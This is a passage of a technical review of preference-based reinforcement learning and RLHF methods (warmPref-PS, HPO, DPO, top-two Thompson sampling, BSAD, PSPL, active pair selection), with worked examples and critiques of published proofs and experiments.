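Their main theorem bounds the cumulative regret over $T$ rounds, averaged over the prior and the possible datasets:

$$\sqrt{T f_2\big(\ln f_2 + f_1\ln(K/f_1)\big)} \;+\; 2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;\big(T\tilde f_1 + 1\big), \qquad f_1 = \tilde f_1 + \tfrac1T.$$

The old labels narrow the $K$ arms to a smaller set. The number $f_1$ bounds the chance that this set misses the best arm, and $f_2$ bounds its expected size. If the dataset left only the best arm, the learner would have almost nothing to explore. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the regret stays constant when the dataset is very large and the rater is nearly perfect.

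The conclusion is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. The set contains every arm that has won at least one comparison or never appears in the dataset. With ten arms, a perfect rater and a huge dataset, at least nine arms remain, because every arm except the worst has beaten another. Yet the formula for $f_2$ falls below 1 as the data improve, which is impossible for the size of a set that almost always contains the best arm. A set of arms that have never lost would shrink as intended, at least with a perfect rater.

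The experiments are better evidence. By default they used ten arms with four features, 20 old labels, 100 online rounds, $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 100$. Results were averaged over five runs. The main baselines were ordinary posterior sampling and a similar algorithm called LinTS, neither of which uses the old labels. In the easiest of four variants, which had two features and weakly correlated arms, cumulative regret was 58.2 for posterior sampling, 53.2 for LinTS and 32.7 for warmPref-PS. In the hardest, which had five features and strongly correlated arms, the regrets were 64.2, 59.6 and 34.8.

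Even five labels from a rater with $\beta = 5$ reduced regret by 25% to 50%. Regret fell further with more labels, a more consistent rater or a more knowledgeable one. The algorithm still beat the baselines when it assumed the wrong $\beta$ or $\lambda$, when it had to estimate $\beta$ from the dataset, and when the simulated rater always chose the arm that seemed better.

These comparisons mostly show that using relevant data is better than ignoring it. One baseline, Hybrid-DPO, does use the old labels. It trains a policy with DPO, infers a reward model from it, and then updates that model with online scores. But it explores crudely, by trying a random arm 16% of the time, which puts it at a disadvantage whatever it learned from the labels. A harder test would be a baseline that fits an ordinary reward model to the old labels and uses it as the prior, without modelling the rater's knowledge.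 Agnihotri and colleagues rejected a similar baseline, arguing that converting preferences to scores would make the comparison unfair.

The default rater is also close to ideal. At $\lambda = 100$, perfectly measured old preferences would be worth up to about 10,000 scores per feature, while the online phase has 100 rounds in total. All the data were synthetic, so the experiments can't show how well the two parameters describe real people. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to whole trajectories with PSPL, which also models the competence of the raters who labelled its offline data.

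An appendix sketches a version of warmPref-PS that can request new preferences. When the two arms with the highest estimated rewards are close, the learner asks the rater to compare them, at a fixed cost. The appendix does not specify what counts as close, and the tests are preliminary.

### Adding new comparisons to old ones

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines existing preferences with newly collected ones in one training loop. Its algorithm, HPO, is stated for trajectories, but its main case is a language model writing one token at a time, where the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens.

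In each round, the current policy and a second sampling policy each produce a response to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The learner adds this pair to its online data, draws $\gamma$ pairs from the old dataset, and minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{\tau\in D_{\text{opt}}}\log\pi(\tau) \;-\; \sum_{(\tau^w,\tau^l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right).$$

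The first sum runs over fresh responses from the sampling policy. Minimising it makes those responses less likely, which pushes the new policy towards responses that the sampling policy rarely produces. The second sum is the DPO loss on old and new pairs together. Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, not the rater's consistency.

HPO places no coverage requirement on the old dataset. Bose and colleagues say that the dataset can greatly reduce the number of online samples needed, even if any offline algorithm trained on it might return an arbitrarily poor policy. The example of brief and detailed messages shows how. The old labels alone can't identify the better policy. But a learner that doesn't know in advance that users want the same style in both messages can learn from those labels that a brief message has the same advantage at both steps,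 which leaves one unknown number instead of two. In a comparison of two brief messages with two detailed ones, the advantage is twice that number, and a majority of three new labels would be right 96% of the time in the example.

Bose and colleagues claim that, for problems with a linear structure, HPO needs fewer samples than any purely online or purely offline method can guarantee. They say that earlier analyses of hybrid training either assumed that the data covered the best policy or didn't measure the gain. HPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest true reward after the penalty. This step is less practical than the rest because a developer could only estimate that value.

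HPO has no equivalent of $\lambda$, because it assumes that one reward function explains both sets of labels. Suppose $\gamma = 1{,}000$, and every pair compares a long reply with a short one. The old raters preferred the long reply 73% of the time, but current users prefer it 27% of the time. After 1,000 new labels, each reply wins half of the combined comparisons. After 3,000, the long reply wins 38.5%, which implies that its reward is 0.47 points lower than the short reply's, when the true difference for current users is 1 point. The old raters' influence fades as new labels arrive, but a learner that modelled their competence could discount their labels sooner.

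### When does DPO need fresh data?

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The existing dataset compares only the first two, and the first wins 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the first reply is 2.7 times as likely as the second. A policy that gives the three replies probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% has this ratio, but so does one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. Both policies have the same loss, even if the third reply is terrible.

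In practice, training starts from the reference policy and often stops before the policy has moved far from it. But the loss does not keep the third reply's probability at 10%, and updates to a neural network can change the probabilities of replies that are not in the data.

Correcting this fault requires new samples from the policy but no new human labels. Ordinary RLHF computes its penalty on the policy's own replies, which in the example gives 0.10 points for the first policy and 1.77 for the second. The second policy can then score higher only if the reward model greatly overrates the third reply. Bose and colleagues mention a different method, also called Hybrid Preference Optimization, that adds unlabelled online data to offline DPO. "Online" can therefore mean new replies, new human judgements or both, and a gain from new replies alone doesn't show that developers need new judgements.

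New labels become important when the reference policy rarely writes the best replies. Agnihotri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues, which found that sampling from the current policy is crucial in that case. Agnihotri and colleagues also found in simulation that warmPref-PS did better than DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss) when the best policy was far from the reference. However, warmPref-PS received online scores that the other two didn't, so the result doesn't isolate the value of new preference labels.

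Sampling from the current policy also doesn't guarantee that a rare reply will appear. If a reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a dataset of 5,000 pairs has a 37% chance of missing it. The chance is the same for 5,000 online pairs if training doesn't make that reply more likely. For this reason, some online methods add a term like the first sum in HPO's loss. For one of them, XPO, the shortfall is guaranteed to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels.

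The benefit varies widely between experiments. It was large in Pace and colleagues' simulated sepsis task, but part of that gain came from a better model of how patients respond, which old preference labels could not have supplied. It was small when Chen and colleagues took both replies in each pair from the current policy instead of only one. But both versions of their training used new replies in every round, so a purely offline dataset could lag further behind.

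## How is the best policy identified from a limited number of comparisons?

Suppose a learner is 95% sure, based on old preference data, that an assistant should open with a clarifying question instead of an instant answer. Whichever opening is better earns one more point per conversation. The learner can make 20 new comparisons, each between two conversations. In each comparison, it can use the favoured opening in both conversations or use each opening once.

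If only the reward lost during these 20 rounds matters, the learner should run the favoured opening twice in each round. This loses nothing if questions are better and one point per round if they aren't, so the expected cumulative regret is 1 point. Running both openings always includes the worse one, so it loses half a point per round, or 10 points in total.

If only the final choice matters, the learner should try both openings. Comparing two conversations that both open with a question doesn't show how questions compare with instant answers, so the chance of choosing the wrong opening stays at 5%. Twenty comparisons between the two openings reduce it to about 0.5%. If the chosen assistant then holds 10,000 conversations, this improvement is worth about 450 points, far more than the 10 points lost during the comparisons.

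The second learner is doing best-policy identification. Agnihotri and colleagues, in their paper on best-policy learning, argue that this goal suits language models because people usually judge the finished system, not its behaviour during training. The argument is weaker when the trials involve real users, who suffer from poor policies. Even then, a learner has little reason to keep running clearly bad policies. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, notes that the rules that find the best treatment fastest in a clinical trial also give fewer patients very poor treatments.

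A developer can fix the number of labels and look for the best policy that can be found with them, or set a maximum chance of error and collect labels until the learner meets it. The target may be the exact best policy or one close to it. For finding a policy close to the best, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from trajectory preferences alone. It has the same guarantee on the amount of data as the paper's algorithm for learning from each trajectory's total reward.

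Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, relax the goal further by requiring the learner only to find a policy whose expected reward reaches a given threshold, or report that none exists. The learner can then stop without determining which of two nearly equal good policies is better. They study numerical rewards. Preference labels determine only differences in reward, so with preferences the developer would have to set the threshold relative to a known policy, such as half a point above the current assistant's expected reward.

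### Top-two Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is posterior sampling applied to a bandit: the learner draws a random value for each option from the posterior and tries the option with the highest draw. It therefore tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best, which works well for cumulative regret but makes it slow to confirm which option is best. Russo points out that it eventually spends almost all its trials on the current favourite, so it needs a huge number of trials to rule out the alternatives.

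For example, suppose a learner has 1,000 noisy scores to divide between two options. If it gives 990 to the favourite and 10 to the other, the variance of the estimated gap between them is proportional to $1/990 + 1/10 = 0.101$, and almost all of it comes from the option with only 10 scores. An even split gives $1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004$, about 25 times less.

Russo's top-two Thompson sampling changes how the learner picks an option:

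1. Draw a value for every option. The highest is the leader.
2. With a fixed probability, often one half, try the leader.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing new values until a different option comes out highest. Try this challenger.
4. Update the beliefs and repeat.

Suppose options A, B and C have a 90%, 8% and 2% chance of being the best. Thompson sampling tries them with those probabilities. The top-two rule with a fair coin tries A about 50% of the time, B about 40% and C about 10%. Most of the trials shifted away from A go to B, its most likely rival, and the rest go to C.

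Russo proves that the probability that a wrong option is best shrinks exponentially as measurements accumulate. With a fair coin, the exponent is at least half the best that any rule could achieve, so in the long run the method needs at most twice as many measurements as the best possible rule. In fourteen test problems, the fair coin did about as well as a coin with the best-tuned probability. The proof assumes that the options are few enough to list, that the learner measures each one directly, and that the prior meets fairly strong conditions.

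*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to other kinds of measurement. It also shows that the leader can be the option with the best average so far instead of one chosen by a random draw. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) applies the method to public health policies.

With preferences, the learner can compare the leader with the challenger directly, so it doesn't need the coin. In the opening example, it would compare a question with an instant answer every time. But redrawing can take a lot of computation. If the learner is 99.9% sure of the leader, it needs about 1,000 draws on average to find a challenger, and when the options are policies, each draw requires solving a planning problem.

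### Working backwards from the last step

A learner can also identify the best policy one action at a time, without estimating any rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) does this with an algorithm called Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD).

BSAD starts at the last step of an episode, where actions have no later consequences. Once it has found the best action in every state at that step, it moves back one step. There it compares actions by taking each one and then following the policy already found for the remaining steps. That policy is the best available, so a difference in the results reflects the action being tested.

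For each state at the current step, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a candidate action from those that might still beat all the others.
2. Pick as its opponent the action with the highest plausible chance of beating the candidate.
3. Run episodes until the state has come up $M$ times with the candidate and $M$ times with the opponent, finishing each episode with the policy already found.
4. Show the rater the two batches, from the current step onwards, and ask which has the higher average reward.
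5. Stop testing when one action beats every other with a win rate that is confidently above one half.

The learner steers towards states it has rarely reached in the earlier steps of each episode, so it can test all the states at the current step at roughly the same time.

The batches are necessary because the action with the highest average reward may lose most single comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a risky action occasionally earns a large reward. Suppose it earns 10 with probability 10% and 0.5 otherwise, while a safe action always earns 1. The risky action has the higher average, 1.45, but a rater who compares one trajectory of each will prefer the safe one 90% of the time. More labels of this kind would only reinforce the mistake, as in the earlier example where trajectory DPO learned to ask too few questions.

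Comparing batches of trajectories reduces the effect of luck. With up to 18 trajectories per batch, the risky action wins the comparison if it earns the large reward at least once. This happens 52% of the time with $M = 7$ trajectories per batch and 85% of the time with $M = 18$.

### What BSAD guarantees

With probability of about $1-\delta$, BSAD returns the exact best policy after at most

$$K = \tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{H^3 S A^3 M \log(1/\delta)}{\bar\Delta^2\, p^2}\right)$$

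episodes, where $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions and the notation hides constants and other logarithms. $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which the best action's chance of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half. $p$ measures how hard it is to reach the least accessible state, and is the highest probability with which any policy gets there. If even the best route reaches some state only 10% of the time, the factor $1/p^2$ is 100.

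The batch size affects the bound in two ways, through $M$ itself and through $\bar\Delta$. In the risky example, $M/\bar\Delta^2$ is about 15,000 at $M = 7$, 147 at $M = 18$ and 332 at $M = 50$. Small batches make the comparisons too close, and large ones use more episodes than necessary. A developer can't calculate the best size without knowing the rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that a batch size of order $D^2/\Delta^2$ is always enough, where $D$ is the largest possible trajectory reward and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and another. In the example this is about 490, ignoring constants, although 7 is enough.

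The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The rater makes no mistakes and always picks the batch with the higher average reward.
- One deterministic policy is best from every state at every step. This holds automatically when the trajectory's reward is a sum of step rewards, but BSAD also allows other rewards that meet the condition.
- The best action in each state is unique. The duel between two equally good actions might otherwise never end.
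- The states and actions are few enough to list, and some policy can reach every state.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method extends to raters who sometimes err, with a smaller $\bar\Delta$. They conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than learning from rewards, measured in episodes. BSAD needs few labels, at most one per $2M$ episodes, but each label covers $2M$ trajectories. At $M = 18$, a person has to read 36 conversations and judge which batch of 18 was better on average. Zhang and colleagues think this shouldn't be much harder than comparing single trajectories if the batches are reasonably sized, but they didn't test it on people.

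The BSAD experiment uses the risky example with a large reward of 10 and a second copy of the opening state. With batches of 2 or 4, BSAD chose the wrong policy. With larger batches it found the right one, and the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose as the batches grew, as the bound predicts. It did almost as well as Q-learning, a standard method that was given the true rewards, and better than methods that fitted a reward model to preferences. The results are averaged over 100 runs, but the problem has only two steps, two actions and a few states, and its design makes single comparisons misleading.

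BSAD cannot use old comparisons and must learn about each state separately. A reward model can apply what it learns about one state to others, which matters more when labels are scarce.

### PSPL

Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), an algorithm by Agnihotri and colleagues, starts from existing trajectory comparisons and then uses a fixed number of new ones. It models both the environment and the reward.

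The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. As in warmPref-PS, the rater judges by slightly different weights $\vartheta$, with consistency $\beta$ and knowledgeability $\lambda$. The learner starts with a normal prior over $\theta$ and, for each state and action, a Dirichlet prior over the next state, which it can update by counting observed transitions.

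The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Multiply the prior over the reward weights by the probability of the old labels.
2. Update the beliefs about the environment by counting the transitions in the old trajectories.
3. Draw two complete models, run the best policy for each, and ask the rater which trajectory is better, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS).
4. Update both distributions with the label and the new transitions, and repeat from step 3 until the $K$ new labels run out.
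5. Return the policy that is best for the most probable model.

The assistant can ask, which loses 1 point, or answer at once, which gains 1. If the learner estimates from the old data that the chance of a reply is 75%, its first draw might put that chance at 82% and the value of the second turn after a reply at 3.2. Asking is then worth $-1 + 0.82 \times 3.2 = 1.62$, more than the 1 point for answering, so the first policy asks. The second draw might give 55% and 2.6, which makes asking worth only 0.43, so the second policy answers. The rater then compares the two conversations.

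The old trajectories can also provide evidence about the reward beyond their labels. If a skilled policy produced them, its frequent choices are probably good. PSPL's prior includes a term for this evidence, but the practical version treats that term as a constant, so the evidence goes unused.

### The bootstrap approximation

The practical version, Bootstrapped PSPL, approximates the random draws as Bootstrapped warmPref-PS does, by finding the most probable weights for randomly altered data. Apart from added terms for the transitions, its loss differs from the earlier one only in how it treats new feedback. In place of the squared errors on scores, it has

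$$-\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big(\beta\langle z_t,\vartheta\rangle\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the winner's features minus the loser's in new comparison $t$. The learner keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and shifts the prior at random. It does this twice per round to get two models.

The practical version also returns the policy for one more randomly drawn model, rather than the policy for the most probable model. If a learner is 95% sure which of two policies is better, returning the more probable one is wrong 5% of the time. Returning a draw is wrong 9.5% of the time, because the learner can draw the worse policy even when the more probable one is better. Minimising the unaltered loss once at the end would avoid the extra errors.

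### Is PSPL a top-two method?

PSPL has the same online loop as DPS, although Agnihotri and colleagues call PSPL a top-two algorithm. Neither algorithm draws again when its two policies are the same.

| | DPS | PSPL | Top-two sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Random draw | Random draw | Random draw |
| Second policy | Independent draw | Independent draw | Redraw until it differs |
| Same policy twice, if 95% sure of the better of two | 90% of rounds | 90% of rounds | Never |
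| Intended for | Cumulative regret | Final policy | Final choice |

PSPL uses the same loop as DPS, with the logistic link, a model of the rater's competence and a prior built from old preferences. These changes can make each label more useful, but they don't direct more comparisons to the most likely rival. In the opening example, only about 2 of the 20 rounds would compare a question with an instant answer.

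The waste is smaller when the environment is random, because two runs of the same policy can turn out differently and comparing them still provides information about the reward. For example, if one user replies to the question and another gives up, the label helps estimate how much the reply is worth.

Adding the redraw would also help less with policies than with a short list of options. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, so two draws will nearly always differ somewhere. But they may differ only in states the assistant hardly ever reaches, in which case their trajectories would look the same. A useful top-two rule for policies would have to require a meaningful difference in behaviour, perhaps measured by the distance between the policies' average features.

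### The regret bound

Agnihotri and colleagues present what they describe as the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for learning from preferences. "Bayesian" means that the regret is an average over the problems that the prior considers possible. With probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln(SAH/\delta_1)\big)-\ln(SAH/\delta_1)}},$$

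$$\delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of old comparisons and $\gamma$ bounds the chance that the rater picked the worse trajectory. For a fixed $N$, the regret shrinks as

$$\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K},$$

up to logarithms, so four times as many new labels halve it. It also appears to shrink exponentially with the size of the old dataset.

The proof multiplies two quantities under the square root. One is the chance that the learner's policy is wrong, which $\delta_2$ is meant to bound using only the old data. The other is the average squared error in the value of that policy, which the new data should reduce. The proof appears to have gaps in both parts. The objections below come from reading the proof, not from a published critique.

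A learner can overrate a policy because it is wrong about the transitions or the reward. The proof starts with both errors, but the next line includes only the transition error. That step would be valid if the learner already knew the reward. In a one-step problem there are no transition errors, so the argument would imply zero regret before any labels are collected.

In PSPL's model, new labels also reflect the rater's weights $\vartheta$, so a reward term can't vanish as $K$ grows. If the true gap between two policies and the rater's error about it both follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the learner returns the worse policy in a quarter of cases even with unlimited labels, although the bound falls to zero.

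For the transition part, the proof also relies on an impossible claim to obtain the factor $K$ in the denominator. It requires the learner to visit every state-action pair more than $4H$ times in expectation in each episode, but an episode has only $H$ steps. The inequality resembles a standard condition on total visits over many episodes, which holds only for pairs the learner has visited often enough.

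Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound on the final policy does include the reward, through the term $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$ for $d$ features and $T$ labels. A repaired bound for PSPL would presumably need a similar term and another for the rater's mistaken ideas.

$\delta_2$ has no coverage term, so if $\gamma$ is 0.5, 1,000 old comparisons give a $\delta_2$ of about $3\times10^{-14}$ whichever trajectories they compare. This conflicts with the earlier example of brief and detailed messages, where even a million stored comparisons couldn't identify the better policy.

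The proof reaches this figure by building a policy from counts. For each state and step, an action's net count is the number of times it appeared in winning trajectories minus the number of times it appeared in losing ones. If the net counts of a state's actions add up to at least a certain share of $N$, the policy takes the action with the highest net count. Otherwise it picks at random from the actions whose net count is zero or negative. The proof treats every comparison as evidence about every state, as if the winner almost always passed through it and the loser almost never did.

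An example with one opening state shows that this policy can't be right. Suppose that in each of 1,000 old comparisons, one trajectory opened with a question and the other with an instant answer, and the question won 700 times. The question's net count is $700 - 300 = 400$, and the answer's is $-400$. Both trajectories in every pair pass through the opening state, so the counts there add up to zero, and the policy chooses at random from the actions without a positive count. The only such action is the instant answer, which lost 700 of the 1,000 comparisons. PSPL doesn't use this policy, but the bound relies on the policy being right.

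Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage worsens the bound by raising the estimated chance of a rater's error, but their formula for that chance contains no visit counts. Their analysis of one-step problems does have a coverage term, $(1-\mu_{\min})^{2N}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of sampling the rarest action. If that probability is 0.1%, the best action has up to a 13.5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 comparisons. The theorem for trajectories has no equivalent term.

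**The sign in the rater's error.** The formula for the chance of a rater's error, in Lemma 4.3 of the paper, is

$$\gamma = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,N)}}{\lambda} - \beta\Delta_{\min}\right) + \frac1N,$$

where $B$ limits the size of a trajectory's features and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest reward gap in the old data. A less knowledgeable rater has a smaller $\lambda$, which makes the first term in the exponent more negative and the error smaller. With $\beta = B = 1$, four features, 1,000 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, the formula gives an error of 60% for a rater with $\lambda = 10$ and 1.6% for one with $\lambda = 1$.

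The term has a plus sign earlier in the derivation, where a larger difference between $\vartheta$ and $\theta$ correctly makes an error more likely. The sign changes when the proof substitutes a bound on that difference. Keeping the plus sign would give errors of about 58% and 98% for the two raters at that step, and the bound would fall below one half only if $\lambda$ were above about 41. The paper's one-step analysis keeps the correct sign in its coverage result, but its regret bound uses the faulty formula.

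Because of these faults, a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many old or new comparisons PSPL needs. The faults don't show that PSPL chooses bad policies.

### Experiments on simulated tasks

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Bootstrapped PSPL on two standard control problems. In RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current towards a larger one. MountainCar is the underpowered-car problem used earlier to test DPS. Simulated raters supplied the preferences, and the results cover five independent runs.

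Agnihotri and colleagues report that PSPL outperformed two baselines, DPS and LPbRL (Pacchiano and colleagues' logistic method). PSPL started with 1,000 old comparisons from a rater with $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 50$. DPS used the old dataset to initialise its models of the environment and the reward. LPbRL started with no old data, because its paper doesn't explain how to include any.

PSPL's advantage over LPbRL could come entirely from its 1,000 extra comparisons. The test against DPS is fairer because both methods had the old data. But PSPL and DPS share an online loop, so the difference between them must come from the link, the rater model or how they use the old labels, not from a better choice of which policies to compare. Separating these three causes would require versions of PSPL that change one part at a time. Testing the exploration itself would also require comparing PSPL with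 random pairs and with a true top-two rule, given the same prior and number of labels.

In further tests, PSPL's regret fell when the old dataset was larger or its rater was more consistent or more knowledgeable. More data helped even when $\beta$ was only 5. A method that uses rater competence properly should behave this way, but the simulated raters followed the same model that the learner assumed.

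Other tests relaxed that assumption. In one, the rater always chose the trajectory that seemed better. In others, the learner had the wrong value of $\beta$ or $\lambda$. PSPL's performance worsened as the assumed values moved further from the true ones, but it still did better than the baselines.

This robustness matters because a developer won't know either value. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta$ by maximum likelihood, or from how varied the actions in the old dataset are, since a careless rater leaves more uniform action counts. They acknowledge that $\lambda$ can't really be estimated from one rater in one environment, because that gives only one example of how far a rater's weights are from the true ones.

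They also compared PSPL with DPO and IPO on both tasks, but the results don't establish their conclusion that online training is necessary to identify the best policy. PSPL had more data, because DPO and IPO received no new comparisons, and it planned with an explicit model of the environment, while DPO and IPO trained small neural networks. Online training is also unnecessary when the existing data cover the best policy well.

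### Experiments on images

The last experiment uses Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of over 500,000 human choices between two images made from the same prompt. The image generator starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, which Agnihotri and colleagues treat as a trajectory. At each step, the state is the prompt and the unfinished image, and the action is the noise that the model predicts and removes.

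The old data consisted of 50,000 human preferences. The researchers then grouped the prompts into clusters and ran 100,000 online episodes for each cluster. They shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels to make these runs feasible. They left out LPbRL because its search would have been too large, so DPS was the only baseline.

A simulated rater supplied the online labels, always choosing the image with the higher score. The score combined 70% of the output of ImageReward, an automatic reward model, with 30% of the output of another model that rates how attractive an image is. The researchers then used the same formula to score the final images, averaging over ten attempts. PSPL's images scored higher than those of DPS in the examples they show, over five runs. Training took 3.7 hours for PSPL and 3.5 for DPS.

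The experiment shows that PSPL can raise an automatic score using yes-or-no answers derived from that score. It doesn't test whether people would prefer the resulting images. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend learning from preferences partly because a policy can exploit the flaws of a reward model. Here the same reward model determines the outcome of every online comparison and the final test score, so an image that exploits its flaws does well on both.

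The trajectories add little in this case. Once the model predicts the noise, the next unfinished image follows automatically, so no user or environment acts between the steps. The people who labelled Pick-a-Pic saw only the finished images, so their choices compare responses rather than the 50 steps that produced them.

The reward features also limit what the learner can infer from the labels. For each step, it records how well the finished image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise and the step number. Every trajectory has the same 50 step numbers, so that feature cancels in every comparison. Within a trajectory, the match with the prompt is the same at all 50 steps. The learner can therefore use the labels only to learn how this linear reward should weigh the finished image's match against the total predicted noise.

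The number of online labels is also large. Agnihotri and colleagues motivate PSPL with the case of a developer who has plenty of old data but can collect only a few new preferences. In this experiment, however, each cluster used twice as many new labels as there were old ones in total. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 111 hours to label one cluster.

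## Does choosing comparisons actively save labels when training generative models?

PSPL's image experiment had no random-selection baseline, so it can't show whether choosing comparisons saved labels. Four studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 include one, but their results conflict. In the study most favourable to active selection, 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs trained a better model than 60,000 random ones. In the least favourable, random pairs did about as well as chosen ones or better, and choosing took 20 times as long. All four studies compare single replies to one prompt, the case $H = 1$, and none collected new labels from people.

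### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of picking the two replies that a judge compares. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters each wrote a reply. An ensemble of 20 small reward models estimated each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule picked two of the 30 replies, the judge labelled the pair, and the ensemble retrained after every 64 prompts. The judge, another language model called Qwen3-235B, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and the reply with the higher average won.

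The researchers then used the pairs from each rule to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train an ordinary reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column uses RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Rule | Replies judged per prompt | Winner's average score | Loser's average score | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
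|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling works much like the top-two rule, redrawing plausible rewards until a different reply has the highest reward. It found good replies, but comparing two good replies taught the model little. Of the two new rules, DRTS pairs the reply with the highest reward in one draw with the reply with the lowest reward in another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one reply could plausibly beat the other by the most.

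This is surprising in terms of Fisher information, because an easily predicted label provides little information about the reward. But DPO also trains on each pair directly, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. DeltaQwen always pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's reply as the winner. It had the highest DPO gain without using any labels, although its pairs produced a poor reward model. On these benchmarks, much of the benefit of well-chosen pairs came from the contrast between the replies.

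The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough comes from the DPO runs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset, the source of the prompts. The DPO average also depends heavily on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS still gains clearly more than random pairs (8.3 points compared with 3.6).

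With DPO, DRTS gained an average of 11.4 points over five repeat runs and DeltaUCB gained 10.1, both more than twice the gain from random pairs. But their reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 that random pairs gained in a single run. The main results used settings picked from a grid of 12 by benchmark performance, which may explain some of the drop.

The training method matters too. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, a difference of about the same size as the variation between repeat runs. Random pairs needed the large dataset to gain that much, so choosing pairs could still save labels even when final scores are close.

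The ensemble takes its features from a reward model that other developers had already trained for this purpose, so the 5,000 to 10,000 labels don't include the preference labels used to train that model. A developer in a new field, with no good reward model to start from, may save fewer labels.

### Exploration with uncertainty estimates

The ensemble in that study is an epistemic neural network, which is designed to estimate how much uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Melikidze and colleagues took most of its architecture settings from a 2024 paper by Dwaracherla and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, which had adapted double Thompson sampling to train reward models. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. The uncertainty estimates were useful only with a selection rule that favored contrast.

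*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also uses an epistemic network, but updates the reward model and the language model continually as choices between replies arrive. It picks comparisons by how informative they are expected to be, and adds a small positive amount to every reward signal the language model receives. The paper reports large gains in data efficiency, measured by the win rate over a baseline policy after a given number of choices. It projects, but has not yet shown, that the gain will grow with more data. Active selection can't be credited with the whole gain, because the addition to the reward signal changes how the policy learns from its labels, not which labels it gets. This work, too, compares single replies.

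### Better reward models from human labels

Zhao and Jun tested their near-tie rule on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset has one fixed label for each pair, so the learner only chose which stored labels to reveal. It requested labels in batches of 50 and trained a linear reward model on features from Gemma 2, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed.

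The near-tie rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out labels than random selection and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved more slowly, because it doesn't use the labels already collected. Always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up later. This smallest-gap rule did much worse in a simulation where all the hard pairs differed in the same direction, because it kept selecting those pairs and gained little information about the other directions.

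Zhao and Jun then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks. The near-tie rule beat all five alternatives on average at each of three label budgets, though its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

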